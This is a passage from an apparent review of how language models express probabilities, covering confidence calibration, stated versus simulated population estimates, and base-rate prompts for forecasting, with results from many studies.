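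Rival answers that overlap, such as "1990" and "March 1990", would inflate the total because both can be true. A second, smaller model therefore reduces the weight of rivals that repeat each other or don't contradict the main answer. Without this step, normalising the confidence made calibration worse than leaving it unchanged.

The following results are for Qwen3-8B on 1,000 TriviaQA questions. For the first row, Wang and Stengel-Eskin asked the model whether its answer was correct and read the token probability of "Yes", which they treat as a form of stated confidence.

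| Measure | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Yes, the answer is correct" | 0.240 | 0.817 |
| Token probability of the answer | 0.149 | 0.819 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.236 | 0.785 |
| First row, normalised over rivals | 0.171 | 0.853 |
| DiNCo | 0.097 | 0.879 |

Normalising improved the ranking as well as the calibration, which a fixed formula could not have done. DiNCo divides by a total that differs for each question and tended to be higher for questions the model got wrong. This is good evidence that the exaggeration varies with what the model knows.

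Combining the two measures also ranked answers better than either did alone. The ratings of rival answers must add information that the count lacks, rather than only averaging out noise, because even a count over 100 samples did not match DiNCo's calibration with ten calls. Wang and Stengel-Eskin also found that, of ten candidate answers, the one the model was most likely to write was the one it rated most likely to be correct on only 592 of the 1,000 questions. The model therefore makes partly different errors when it produces answers and when it judges them.

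Other methods did better than DiNCo in some tests. On the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, DiNCo's ECE was 0.177, worse than the 0.104 for the plain token probability. DiNCo also works less well without access to token probabilities. Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested a text-only version with GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be difficult. Its ECE was 0.161, better than the 0.220 for sampled agreement, but its AUROC was 0.605, well below the 0.750 for sampled agreement.

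### Longer reasoning and stated confidence

When a model solves a Bayes problem, its written arithmetic produces the probability. On a factual question, its reasoning produces an answer, and the model then has to judge how likely that answer is to be right. *CALIBER* (2026) trains models to state their confidence both before and after reasoning. It treats the first number as an estimate of the chance that the model will solve the question, and the second as an estimate of the chance that the particular answer it reached is correct.

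Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, varied the amount of reasoning in two models, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, moving from the lowest to the highest level of reasoning raised accuracy by 10.8 points and lowered ECE by 5.5. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose only slightly and ECE rose by more. Reasoning can't do much when a model has never learned the fact, but it can make the answer look better supported.

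Mei and colleagues also looked at questions that a model got wrong at every level of reasoning. Since none of the answers was right, ECE on these questions is the model's average stated confidence. With more reasoning, it rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude. The researchers concluded that reasoning makes models more confident in their mistakes.

That does not necessarily mean reasoning made calibration worse. Suppose a model states 60% confidence in every answer and gets 60% right, and after longer reasoning it states 75% and gets 75% right. It is calibrated both times, but its confidence has risen by 15 points on the questions it gets wrong both times. The SimpleQA result is better evidence of growing overconfidence because it covers right answers as well as wrong ones.

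Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, argue that longer reasoning can cause overconfidence by locking a model into its first hypothesis. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on 47 trick questions, using prompts that asked for anything from no reasoning to a thorough check. Their own figures point the other way:

| | No reasoning | Most reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 95% | 98% |
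| Accuracy | 46% | 74% |
| Overconfidence | 49 points | 25 points |

Confidence was close to its maximum from the start, so nearly all of the change in overconfidence came from changes in accuracy. The study is weak evidence either way. Only 42% of the responses were usable, and the reported ECEs, such as 0.015 with the most reasoning, are inconsistent with the overconfidence figures, because ECE is never smaller than the size of the signed bias.

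A model's ECE can therefore fall without the model getting better at judging its answers. If it always states about 95% confidence, its ECE will fall as its accuracy rises towards 95%. Mei and colleagues saw this pattern in three of their four models, for which the correlation between accuracy and ECE across five question sets was close to −1. The correlation was weaker for Claude, at −0.69, which suggests that Claude adjusted its confidence more to the difficulty of the questions.

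Mei and colleagues gave a model's reasoning to a fresh copy of the same model, told it to look for flaws, and asked how likely the original answer was to be right. This reduced overconfidence in o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but increased it in Claude.

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, found a clearer change in bias, but on a different task. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and asked it to guess whether the scientists had labelled their confidence in each one low, medium, high or very high. As the reasoning budget grew from zero to 384 tokens, the model's overestimate of the scientists' confidence grew from 6% to 21.3%. Accuracy rose from 41.7% to 45.0% with a short budget, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576. In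 a similar test on whether substances cause cancer, the overestimate grew from 15.6% to 35.6%.

These figures are the model's ratings of how strong the scientific evidence is, which is different from its confidence in its own answers. They suggest that a moderate amount of reasoning can raise an estimate without making it more accurate. Letting the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro search the web raised its accuracy from 48.7% to 89.3%. Lacombe and colleagues take this to mean that models need better information more than longer reasoning. However, the IPCC reports are online with their confidence labels, so the model may have looked up the answers.

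### Token probabilities and agreement after reasoning

Reasoning has a much clearer effect on token probabilities. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) studied models that answer questions about images. It measured how well each score ranked right answers above wrong ones, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Unlike ECE, this measure depends little on how many answers are right. The results below are for Qwen3-VL-8B, without and with a prompt to reason step by step.

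| Questions | Accuracy | Ranking by token probability | Ranking by agreement among ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breeds in pet photos | 79% → 76% | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.53 → 0.26 |
| General knowledge (OK-VQA) | 56% → 52% | 0.53 → 0.24 | 0.44 → 0.48 |
| Expert subjects (MMMU-Pro) | 38% → 46% | 0.45 → 0.12 | 0.11 → 0.43 |
| Mathematics (MathVista) | 64% → 70% | 0.43 → 0.22 | 0.35 → 0.68 |

Token probabilities became a worse guide on all four sets, including the two where reasoning made the model more accurate. Agreement became a better guide on every set except the pet photos, which call for recognition more than reasoning.

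According to Welch and colleagues, the decline occurs because the token probability after reasoning measures how well the answer fits that reasoning. If the reasoning ends with "so the ruler is 3 inches long", the model is almost certain to write "3 inches" next, whether or not that is correct. Agreement among sampled answers still reflects uncertainty about the answer, because it averages over different lines of reasoning.

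They tested this explanation by blanking out every mention of the final answer in the model's reasoning and measuring that answer's token probability again. On 3,900 OK-VQA questions, the ranking score rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 the model scored without reasoning. Blanking out the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. All three readings with reasoning used the same answers and grades, so a change in accuracy cannot explain the improvement.

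Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, reports a similar problem with token probabilities but is less optimistic about agreement. Turning reasoning on in the same model could reverse the meaning of the answer's token probability, so that a higher value predicted an error. In all ten comparisons, reasoning also made two independently drawn wrong answers more likely to match.

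This is compatible with the finding that reasoning makes agreement a better guide to whether an answer is right. Suppose reasoning raises typical agreement from 60% to 95% on questions the model gets right, and from 40% to 65% on those it gets wrong. The difference between the two groups grows from 20 to 30 points, which makes them easier to tell apart. But anyone who treats agreement as a probability will now assign the wrong answers a 65% chance of being right, instead of 40%. Althoubi also tried weighting each sample's vote by various measures of confidence. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and question set reliably chose better answers than a simple majority vote.

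## Estimates of how common things are in a population

Researchers can check a model's estimate of a population share against a survey one question at a time, which they can't do with its confidence in a trivia answer. The two main ways to get such an estimate are to ask the model for the percentage, or to have it answer the survey question many times, each time in the role of someone from the population, and count the answers. Social scientists already use simulated respondents to test questionnaires before paying for real interviews.

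### The original comparison

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, asked five models how groups such as Democrats, or people from a particular country, would answer multiple-choice questions about politics, values and books. They obtained each distribution in up to three ways: the model stated the percentages, wrote a sequence of 30 answers such as "ABBBAAB…" in one reply, or chose a single letter, in which case the researchers read the token probabilities of all the letters. The table gives the average total variation distance from the real answers. For the last column, they first adjusted the temperature to make the token probabilities less extreme.

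| Model | Stated percentages | 30 answers in one reply | Token probabilities | Token probabilities, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 | 0.273 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 | 0.296 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 | 0.469 |

Every model was most accurate when it stated its estimates. Raw token probabilities were less accurate than giving every option an equal share, which scores 0.363. Rescaling them removed most of the distortion for the two GPT models but little of it for Llama, so a fixed formula cannot always correct it.

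Meister and colleagues called the difference between the first two columns the "knowledge-to-simulation gap". It ranged from 9% for GPT-3.5 to 44% for Anthropic's Opus. Some of this gap may be noise, since even 30 random draws from the true distribution would differ from it by 0.115 on average. A list written in one reply also differs from 30 separate samples, and token probabilities are a better guide to what separate simulated respondents would answer. The gap is much larger when measured with token probabilities.

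The stated percentages were not especially good either. On the two question sets that crowdworkers also attempted, GPT-4's error was 0.204, compared with 0.250 for the crowdworkers. But people are known to be poor at guessing what their political opponents think, so GPT-4's lower error doesn't show that its estimates were accurate.

### Why simulated people agree with one another

In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) tested the two methods on a larger scale with one model, GPT-4o mini. They took 84 policy questions from a 2022 survey of about 60,000 American adults and divided the respondents into 20 groups by ideology, race and gender, giving 1,680 pairs of question and group. For each pair, the model answered the question 20 times as a member of the group, with a justification each time. In separate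 prompts, they asked the model to state the whole group's distribution of answers.

The stated distribution had a lower error in mean sentiment than the simulated one in 72.7% of cases, and it matched the overall shape of opinion better in 77.3%. The biggest difference was in spread. Stated distributions were slightly too wide, while simulated ones were too narrow by about ten times as much. Often all 20 simulated people gave the same answer. This helped only when the real group was nearly unanimous, and simulation sometimes did better than the stated distribution in those cases.

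A model can produce this uniformity by making a sensible guess about each person. Suppose half of a population is urban and half rural, and that 60% of urban people and 55% of rural people support a policy. Overall support is 57.5%. A model that knows only where each person lives, and always gives the more likely answer, will simulate 100% support. If rural support were 45% instead, real support would be 52.5%, but simulated support would drop to 50%. More detail about each person helps only if it changes the most likely answer.

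Özkan (2026), in *Distribution-First Population Simulation*, built characters from the answers of 2,414 real Turkish respondents to the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs and attitudes. The model simulated 40 of these characters at a time, choosing how each would react to a scenario. In separate calls, it stated how the population as a whole would react. Over four scenarios with five runs each, the most common reaction averaged 68.5% among the simulated people and 35.8% in the stated distribution. The comparison doesn't show which method is closer to real behaviour, because nobody had put the scenarios to real people.

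One test used a past Turkish election, for which the true result is known. The largest party won 42.6% of the vote, but simulated voters gave it 88.0%. Özkan explains that the survey did not record what decides votes, such as a voter's identity or view of the candidates, so supporters of rival parties looked alike to the model, as in the urban and rural example but on a larger scale. The distribution the model stated directly was close to the official result, with a total variation distance of 0.051, but the election was well known and the model had probably remembered the result. Recall could also give stated distributions an advantage in other studies that use published surveys, since a model can repeat a remembered percentage more easily than it can reproduce it by simulating one person at a time.

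The loss of variety was worst in scenarios where one answer seemed clearly correct, but it also affected matters of taste. In one scenario about food, 96% of the characters made the same choice. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.3 did not change the spread of simulated survey answers, which stayed at about half the human level, because temperature adds variety to each character's answers and not the missing variety between characters.

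### Too flat and too concentrated

Language models tend to understate how much people's answers vary when they simulate answers, and to exaggerate it when they state the distribution directly. In three models that Özkan tested on survey questions, the standard deviation was 0.40 to 0.56 times the human one for simulated answers and 1.26 to 1.37 times the human one for stated distributions. The stated distributions still matched the human answers better overall, by 7 to 10 points out of 100.

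*Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) found the same pattern in three open models, using questions from the World Values Survey. It measured variety by normalised entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when every option is equally common. Real opinion averaged 0.77. As theory suggests, stated distributions were more varied than real opinion, averaging between 0.83 and 0.87 depending on the model, and token probabilities were less varied, averaging between 0.17 and 0.51.

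A model can score well without much knowledge by stating a flat distribution. When Liu and colleagues ranked 66 countries and regions by how well they matched the stated distributions of OLMo 3.1 32B, Mongolia came second, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolian opinion happened to be split almost evenly between the options. A low average error for stated percentages may therefore partly reflect caution, and comparing the percentages with equal shares is a useful check.

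### Evidence that the route matters less

Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, found much smaller differences between routes. They expressed accuracy as a number of people. A model is worth $r$ respondents if its average squared error equals that of a poll of $r$ people chosen at random:

$$r = \frac{V}{G}$$

Here $G$ is the squared error summed over the answer options, and $V$ is the squared error expected from asking one random person, both averaged over many questions. If every question split 60 to 40, $V$ would be 0.48. A model that always estimated 50–50 would have a $G$ of 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 and be equivalent to 24 respondents. A simulated panel that unanimously chose the majority answer would have a $G$ of 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32 and be equivalent to only 1.5.

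On 961 questions from seven survey programmes, sixteen models were worth between 6 and 23 respondents each. To compare routes, Bang and colleagues used the small open model Qwen3.5-9B:

| Source of the estimate | Worth in respondents, raw | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Stated percentages | 5.7 | 6.5 |
| Token probabilities | 3.9 | 7.0 |
| Equal share for every option | 4.4 | – |

The rescaling used two constants fitted on other surveys. One acts as a temperature, and the other adjusts the share of answers such as "don't know". Raw token probabilities were again worse than giving every answer an equal share, but after rescaling they were about as useful as stated percentages. The errors of the two methods correlated at 0.84.

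Simulated people also did reasonably well. A panel of 16 personas was worth 7.5 respondents for Qwen, compared with 7.0 for its rescaled token probabilities. For Claude Fable 5.2, the panel was worth 22.0 and the stated percentages 23.2. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the panel was worth 16.0 and the stated percentages 20.3. Personas therefore brought no consistent gain, but they did not usually agree on one answer, because panels that did could not be worth this much. Claude's panel was worth more than 16 random people, so its answers must have been more evenly balanced than those of a random sample.

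*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared stating and simulating on nine tasks based on economic games and a personality questionnaire. The next table gives results for two of the tasks. The errors are Wasserstein distances, which measure how far the model's answers would have to move along the scale, on average, to match the human distribution. The scale runs from 0 to 100 for the games and from 1 to 5 for the questionnaire.

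| Model | First moves in games: simulated | First moves in games: stated | Questionnaire answers: simulated | Questionnaire answers: stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.7 | 8.9 | 0.73 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.9 | 6.5 | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3 | 5.4 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Centaur-70B | 16.9 | 32.3 | 0.43 | 0.78 |

The three general-purpose models were far better at stating estimates than at simulating responses. In one game, where a player decides how much of $100 to give a stranger, all nine commercial models had the same simulation error of 25.8, probably because they all gave the same amount every time.

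Centaur-70B shows the reverse pattern. Its developers trained it on data from psychology experiments, in which people often respond differently to the same situation. Across all nine tasks, it ranked second on simulated distributions and last on stated ones. Its simulated answers had 93% of the human standard deviation, compared with 53% to 70% for the leading general-purpose models. Training can therefore reverse the advantage of stated distributions over simulated ones.

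Among the 17 models tested by both routes, the two sets of rankings correlated at 0.51. Huang and colleagues conclude that the routes largely measure a shared ability. That is plausible, but the correlation is moderate and was calculated across models rather than questions. A stronger model could do better by both routes and still make different mistakes with each.

### What correlated errors imply

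The correlation of 0.84 between the two routes' errors in Qwen is more direct evidence, because it compares the routes question by question. If the routes are equally accurate and the errors each adds to their shared error are unrelated, the correlation equals the shared portion of the squared error. Under these assumptions, the routes share 84% of Qwen's squared error, and the other 16% depends on which route is used.

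The benefit of averaging two equally accurate estimates also depends on the correlation $\rho$. Averaging multiplies their worth in respondents by

$$\frac{2}{1+\rho}$$

If the errors in the two estimates were unrelated, their average would have twice the precision (the inverse of error variance) of either one. Because the errors have a correlation of 0.84, the average is only 9% more precise. This favours the hypothesis that most of the error comes from the question, though the evidence is from one small model, and the token probabilities had already been corrected for their main distortion.

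However, two routes can share an error without sharing an internal estimate. If both always gave every option an equal share, their errors would be perfectly correlated because they lacked the same facts, even though neither contained an estimate. Bang and colleagues also found correlations of 0.68 to 0.81 between GPT and Claude models of similar strength, which share no network. Their best combination of all sixteen models was worth 25 respondents, barely more than the best single model at 23. They suggest that all the models draw on much the same public record and so miss the same information.

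If the main problem is missing information, supplying some should help more than asking again in another way. On 246 questions from weekly American polls, Claude Fable 5.2's estimates were as accurate as a poll of 31.2 respondents. Adding the answers of twelve other models raised this figure to 32.7. It rose to 38.5 when the prompt included the real results of three other questions from the same poll, and to 50.5 when it included results for half the poll. The polls were conducted after the models were trained, so the models could not have memorised the answers.

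The improvement was much larger for subgroups, such as women or young voters. When the same model was given the overall result for a question, it went from being worth 27 members of the subgroup to 163. Most of this gain comes from simple arithmetic. Suppose a model guesses that 50% of all voters and 58% of women support a policy, and the real overall figure is 60%. Adding the model's eight-point gap to the real figure gives 68% for women, which is correct if the model was also ten points too low for women. When the model makes the same error for both groups, one real measurement therefore helps a lot, while a second opinion from the same model adds almost nothing because it repeats the error.

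*Speak vs. Know* provides the best evidence that some errors are specific to one way of getting a probability. When Liu and colleagues asked models to answer for a particular country, the most common answer according to the models' stated percentages differed from the one according to their token probabilities on 37% of questions. Changing the temperature cannot remove these differences, because it doesn't change which answer has the highest token probability. The top answers from the two methods were about equally close to the real ones on average, so each method must have done better on some of the questions where they differed.

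That leaves room for a method that picks the better route for each question, but the 37% may overstate it. When opinion is split fairly evenly, two options can be nearly tied, and a difference of a point or two changes which comes first. Liu and colleagues did combine the routes, using a weighted average

$$D = w\,D_{\text{token}} + (1-w)\,D_{\text{stated}}$$

but they chose the weight $w$ to preserve the answer the model would actually give, instead of to match the public. Across six models and three sets of questions, the combined distribution agreed with the token probabilities' top answer 95.6% of the time, up from 71.6% for stated percentages alone. Its variety was almost exactly human. Its total variation distance from human opinion nevertheless rose from 0.288 to 0.338, so a realistic amount of variety does not guarantee accurate percentages.

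Gong and colleagues give another reason to expect that choosing a method for each question could work. Using only the question's wording and the group's description, they could predict about half of the variation in the error of stated percentages on new questions. The same approach failed completely for the error of simulated respondents. A system could therefore learn to predict when a stated percentage is likely to be wrong, but it would be harder to predict when simulation would be more accurate.

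### Errors that remain when models state the percentage

Asking a model directly for an estimate avoids the loss of variety but leaves other errors. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models 400 questions about health, personality and jobs, such as what percentage of Germans score extremely high in conscientiousness. The models had to give an estimate and a 95% interval, a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. The intervals contained it only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and its level of reasoning.

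A method called conformal prediction brought most of the intervals close to 95% coverage. Hobor and colleagues used 30% of the questions to measure how large a model's errors were relative to the width of its intervals, then widened its intervals for the other questions accordingly. If nearly all errors were within four times the stated width, for example, an estimate of 18% with an interval from 15% to 21% would get a new interval from 0% to 42%. The new interval reflects the model's errors more accurately, but it is too wide to be very informative, and the estimate is still 18%.

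On questions from an American health survey, the models' median estimate was 18.0%, while the true median was 40.3%. The estimates seem to reflect an assumption that health conditions are rare. This bias does not fit the idea that stated numbers drift towards 50%, which would have made the estimates too high. The models beat a constant guess of 50% on 97.5% of questions about conditions affecting fewer than 20% of people, but any consistently low guess would do well there. For conditions affecting more than half of people, they beat it only 57.8% of the time.

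More reasoning did not consistently help. GPT-5.2's median error fell from 71% of the true value at low effort to 39% at medium and 37% at high, but Claude Opus 4.5's stayed at about 23% throughout. DeepSeek's reasoning model ran out of tokens on 89% of questions at the lowest setting, and the few it answered were easier, which is the only reason it appeared to get worse with more effort. Across all the reasoning models, more effort widened the intervals without clearly improving how often they contained the true value.

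An earlier benchmark, OpenEstimate, also asked models to express uncertain quantities as probability distributions. According to Hobor and colleagues, six leading models often gave inaccurate and overconfident distributions. Changing how the distributions were elicited helped modestly, and changing the amount of reasoning made little difference.

*Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (Nafar, Venable and colleagues, 2025) tested models on conditional probabilities, such as how common lung cancer is among smokers. These came from 80 published Bayesian networks, which are diagrams that link events by such probabilities. All the non-reasoning models stated probabilities that were better than giving every outcome an equal chance, but token probabilities were worse than random numbers. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did worse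 than their non-reasoning counterparts, and telling models to skip the explanation before their answer made no overall difference.

The form of the question mattered more. For seven of the eight models, asking about each outcome separately and having a program rescale the answers to total 100% worked better than asking for the whole distribution at once. Nafar and colleagues suggest that the first numbers a model writes in a reply can bias the later ones. Jhang found a similar advantage in leaving the rescaling to a program.

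They also combined the stated probabilities with data, by treating each one as if it came from $\alpha$ observed cases. If the model gives an outcome probability $q$, and it occurs in $c$ of $n$ real cases, the combined estimate is

$$\frac{\alpha q + c}{\alpha + n}$$

With $\alpha = 10$, the model's stated probability has the same weight as ten real cases. If that probability is 20% and three of ten real cases are positive, the combined estimate is (2 + 3)/20, or 25%. Combining GPT-4o's probabilities with three real cases gave more accurate estimates than using 30 real cases alone. With 10,000 cases, estimates from the data alone were the most accurate.

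## Forecasts of real events, with and without base-rate prompts

People who forecast real events often start with the base rate, which is how frequently similar events have happened, and then adjust it for the details of the case. Psychologists call this the outside view. The inside view starts with the details instead, and people who take it tend to give them too much weight. Reference-class prompts are meant to give a language model's forecasts the benefit of the outside view.

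### One trial, two base rates

Taking the outside view means choosing a class of similar events, and every event belongs to many classes. For example, the base rate of completion for a Phase 3 cancer trial (a large late-stage test of a treatment) that began in 2020 depends on which other trials are in the class. In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, Fezzi (2026) collected 2,366 Phase 3 cancer trials from a public registry. Of the 1,691 that began by 2015, 84.2% ran to completion instead of stopping early, compared with 75.4% of the 675 that began later.

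Either reference class is defensible. The older one is larger, and its trials have had time to finish. The newer one is closer in date, but it can only include trials that already have results, and it may overrepresent trials that stopped early, since these can report sooner. The choice also affects accuracy. Forecasting 84.2% for every later trial gives a Brier score of 0.193, against 0.185 for 75.4%. The 0.008 difference is larger than the effect of most prompts that Schoenegger and colleagues tested.

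A narrower reference class resembles the event more closely but has fewer cases. In the Clermont-Ferrand example, 15 December is warmer than 8 December in about half of all years. Among years when the 8th was as mild as 8°C, the share falls to about 16%, based on the example's invented averages. But only about five years in 30 would have such a mild 8 December, and a frequency counted from five cases is typically off by 16 percentage points.

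The probability of an event can change with how one classifies it, which philosophers call the reference-class problem. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that this affects all the main interpretations of probability, including the one that treats a probability as a degree of belief, although many think it affects only the view that probabilities are frequencies. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, argues that every probability depends on a choice of which features of a situation to use and which to ignore. For example, the doctors who told the actor Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer presumably used the rate among women with the same gene mutation. They could have given a different number if they had used another category.

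If Höltgen is right, a model that states a percentage directly also depends on some hidden way of classifying the event. A reference-class prompt makes the choice of class explicit, but the model can still choose a poor one.

### Thirty-eight prompts on 100 questions

Schoenegger and colleagues ran the broadest test of such prompts. They put 100 yes-or-no questions to four 2024 models that did not reason before replying: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. The questions resolved in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. One prompt was a plain request for a percentage, and the other 37 added to it or reworded it. For each question and model, they subtracted the plain request's Brier score from each other prompt's score, so a negative difference is an improvement. Their main analysis allowed for differences between questions and between models, and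 corrected for testing 37 prompts at once.

Six of the prompts directly involve recalling cases or calculating in steps. The frequency prompt asked, "Out of 100 similar cases, in how many would the event occur?" The base-rate prompt asked for the historical frequency of similar events as a starting point. Another asked for several reference classes, weighted by how informative each was. The event-decomposition and Fermi-estimate prompts asked the model to split the question into parts. The Bayesian prompt asked for a prior probability, then an update after each new piece of information.

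| Prompt | Change in Brier score | Average forecast | Average distance from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | – | 45.3% | 13.4 points |
| Frequency in 100 similar cases | −0.014 | 42.7% | 15.2 points |
| Base rate first | −0.011 | 42.8% | 15.9 points |
| Several reference classes | −0.004 | 44.3% | 13.9 points |
| Event decomposition | +0.007 | 46.0% | 16.7 points |
| Fermi estimate | +0.008 | 45.6% | 17.2 points |
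| Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 | 47.6% | 19.9 points |

The three reference-class prompts did slightly better than the plain request and the three calculation prompts did worse, but only the Bayesian prompt differed reliably from the plain request. It raised the score by 0.030, where lower is better. The models' average scores ranged from 0.208 to 0.227, and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25, so this increase cancels most or all of their advantage over always answering 50%.

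The gains are less certain. A simpler analysis found the frequency and base-rate prompts reliably better than the plain request, but it treated all the forecasts as independent. They weren't, because four models had answered the same 100 questions and a surprising outcome can make all four forecasts inaccurate. In the main analysis, the frequency prompt has a corrected p-value of 0.774, but the correction seems to have been applied twice. The test statistic implies a p-value of 0.010 before correction, and a single correction raises that to 0.128, so the improvement could still be due to chance.

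The results also don't divide neatly into recall and calculation. Asking the models to reason step by step, without telling them how, changed the score by −0.011, the same as the base-rate prompt. Asking them to split the forecast into time periods changed it by −0.008. The only prompts with a reliable effect were the Bayesian prompt and one that asked for five candidate answers and a choice among them. The five-answer prompt raised the score by 0.033, which is consistent with the trouble Jhang's models had with five estimates.

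### When distance from 50% is an error

The Bayesian prompt moved forecasts furthest from 50%, but that is not a mistake in itself, because calibrated forecasts can lie anywhere between 0% and 100%. A little algebra shows whether the extra distance was justified. For a forecast $f$ and an outcome $o$ of 0 or 1,

$$(f-o)^2 = \tfrac{1}{4} + \left(f-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 - d$$

where $d$ is the forecast's distance from 50% in the direction of the actual outcome, and is negative if the forecast was on the wrong side. A 70% forecast for an event that happens has a $d$ of 0.20 and scores 0.25 + 0.04 − 0.20 = 0.09. The squared term is a penalty for any move away from 50%. A prompt that makes forecasts more extreme therefore improves the score only if it also moves them far enough towards what happens.

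The reported averages and standard deviations imply that the Bayesian prompt raised this penalty from about 0.036 to 0.063, while the average $d$ hardly changed. The forecasts became more extreme but, on average, no closer to the truth. Step-by-step reasoning also made forecasts more extreme, adding about 0.017 to the penalty, but it raised the average $d$ by about 0.033, so the score improved.

A Bayesian calculation can produce too bold a forecast if it counts the same evidence more than once. Suppose mergers of a certain kind go through 20% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 4, and a leaked document doubles the odds to 2 to 4, or 33%. A model might treat the leak, a newspaper report about it and the resulting rise in the share price as three separate pieces of evidence, and double the odds three times, to 8 to 4, or 67%. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest, more generally, that the models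 imitated the form of Bayesian updating without the reasoning behind it. That could have changed since 2024, but a model can still count the same evidence twice even if its arithmetic is perfect.

### Combined prompts and newer models

In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues tested 18 longer prompts on the same 100 questions and added two early reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. Some of these prompts combined instructions that had done well before, but their gains did not add together. The frequency and base-rate prompts together changed the score by −0.004, and the base-rate prompt with step-by-step reasoning made no difference. This is a poor result for the reference-class prompts, because the questions were the same and any luck the prompts had with them the first time should have helped again.

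The only reliable effect was a harmful rise of 0.023. It came from a prompt, written by experienced forecasters, that asked for the odds of the event, then for new odds supposing that each of two or three related statements was true, and then for final odds. Like the Bayesian prompt, it required the model to supply several conditional probabilities and combine them.

The closest thing to a replication with 2026 models is *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026). Models including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5 predicted the results of economics studies from the studies' published plans. A structured reference-class prompt did not systematically improve forecasts across models. The comparison with the earlier study is loose, though, because the models forecast effect sizes rather than probabilities of events.

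Even without a base-rate prompt, the forecasts were more accurate than a base rate. On 862 results from papers released since May 2026, Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for predicting each result from the average of the other papers. The models reasoned at high effort before answering, so they may have considered similar studies without being prompted.

Giving a model an outside number can make its forecast more accurate but less useful as a second opinion. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) reports that showing a model a probability from another source improved its Brier score from 0.1017 to 0.0979. However, the correlation between its forecasts and the outside ones rose from 0.60 to 0.84, and the benefit of combining the two fell by 53%. A base rate in the prompt could have the same effect.

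### When most events do not happen

A prompt can appear to change a model's skill when it only raises or lowers all the forecasts. Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues (2024) encountered this problem in *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?*, which tested Google's PaLM 2, a model whose training data ended in July 2022. They turned strategies that help human forecasters into prompts and tested them on 78 events from a prediction market among Google employees. Lower scores are better, and a plain request scored 0.122, beating the employees' 0.133 and every strategy. Starting from base rates scored 0.156, averaging the forecasts of several invented people scored 0.171, and breaking the event into the steps it required scored 0.190.

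About three-quarters of the events did not happen. PaLM 2 tended to give low probabilities when it answered without an explanation, and higher ones when it had to write a rationale first. Higher forecasts score worse when most events do not happen.

An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that 25 of 100 events happen, and that two prompts produce these forecasts:

| Prompt | Forecast for the 25 that happen | Forecast for the 75 that do not | Brier score | Weighted Brier score | AUROC |
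|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 20% | 20% | 0.190 | 0.340 | 0.50 |
| Strategy | 60% | 45% | 0.192 | 0.181 | 1.00 |

The strategy ranks the events perfectly, while the plain request gives them all the same number. The plain request still has the better Brier score, because 20% is much closer than 45% to the right answer for the 75 events that don't happen. Pratt and colleagues introduced the weighted Brier score to deal with this problem. It averages the score for events that happen with the score for events that don't, and here it gives the strategy the better result.

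The weighted score is biased against forecasts that match the base rate. If a quarter of events happen, someone who gives every event a 25% chance scores 0.31, a worse score than the 0.25 they would get by giving every event 50%.

On the weighted score, averaging over invented people did better than the plain request (0.186 against 0.196), and breaking the event into steps did slightly worse (0.205). The low share of events that happened therefore explains much of these two methods' poor results. The base-rate prompt still came last, at 0.254. No weighting could put it ahead of the plain request, because it scored worse both on events that happened (0.455 against 0.341) and on events that did not (0.053 against 0.050). However, only about 20 of the events happened, so the gap on those events is based on very few cases.

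PaLM 2 gave the events an average probability of 25%. Pratt and colleagues also asked it whether the same events would fail to happen, and it gave an average of 60%. The two averages should total 100% but came to about 86%, so the model tended to give a low number to whatever the question described. Subtracting the second set of answers from 100% gave forecasts with a Brier score of 0.181 instead of 0.122. That change is larger than the effect of any prompt in Schoenegger and colleagues' studies.

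The same confound could account for some of the differences in those studies. The frequency prompt lowered the average forecast by 2.6 points, and the Bayesian prompt raised it by 2.3. Adding a constant $\delta$ to every forecast changes the Brier score by

$$2\delta b + \delta^2$$

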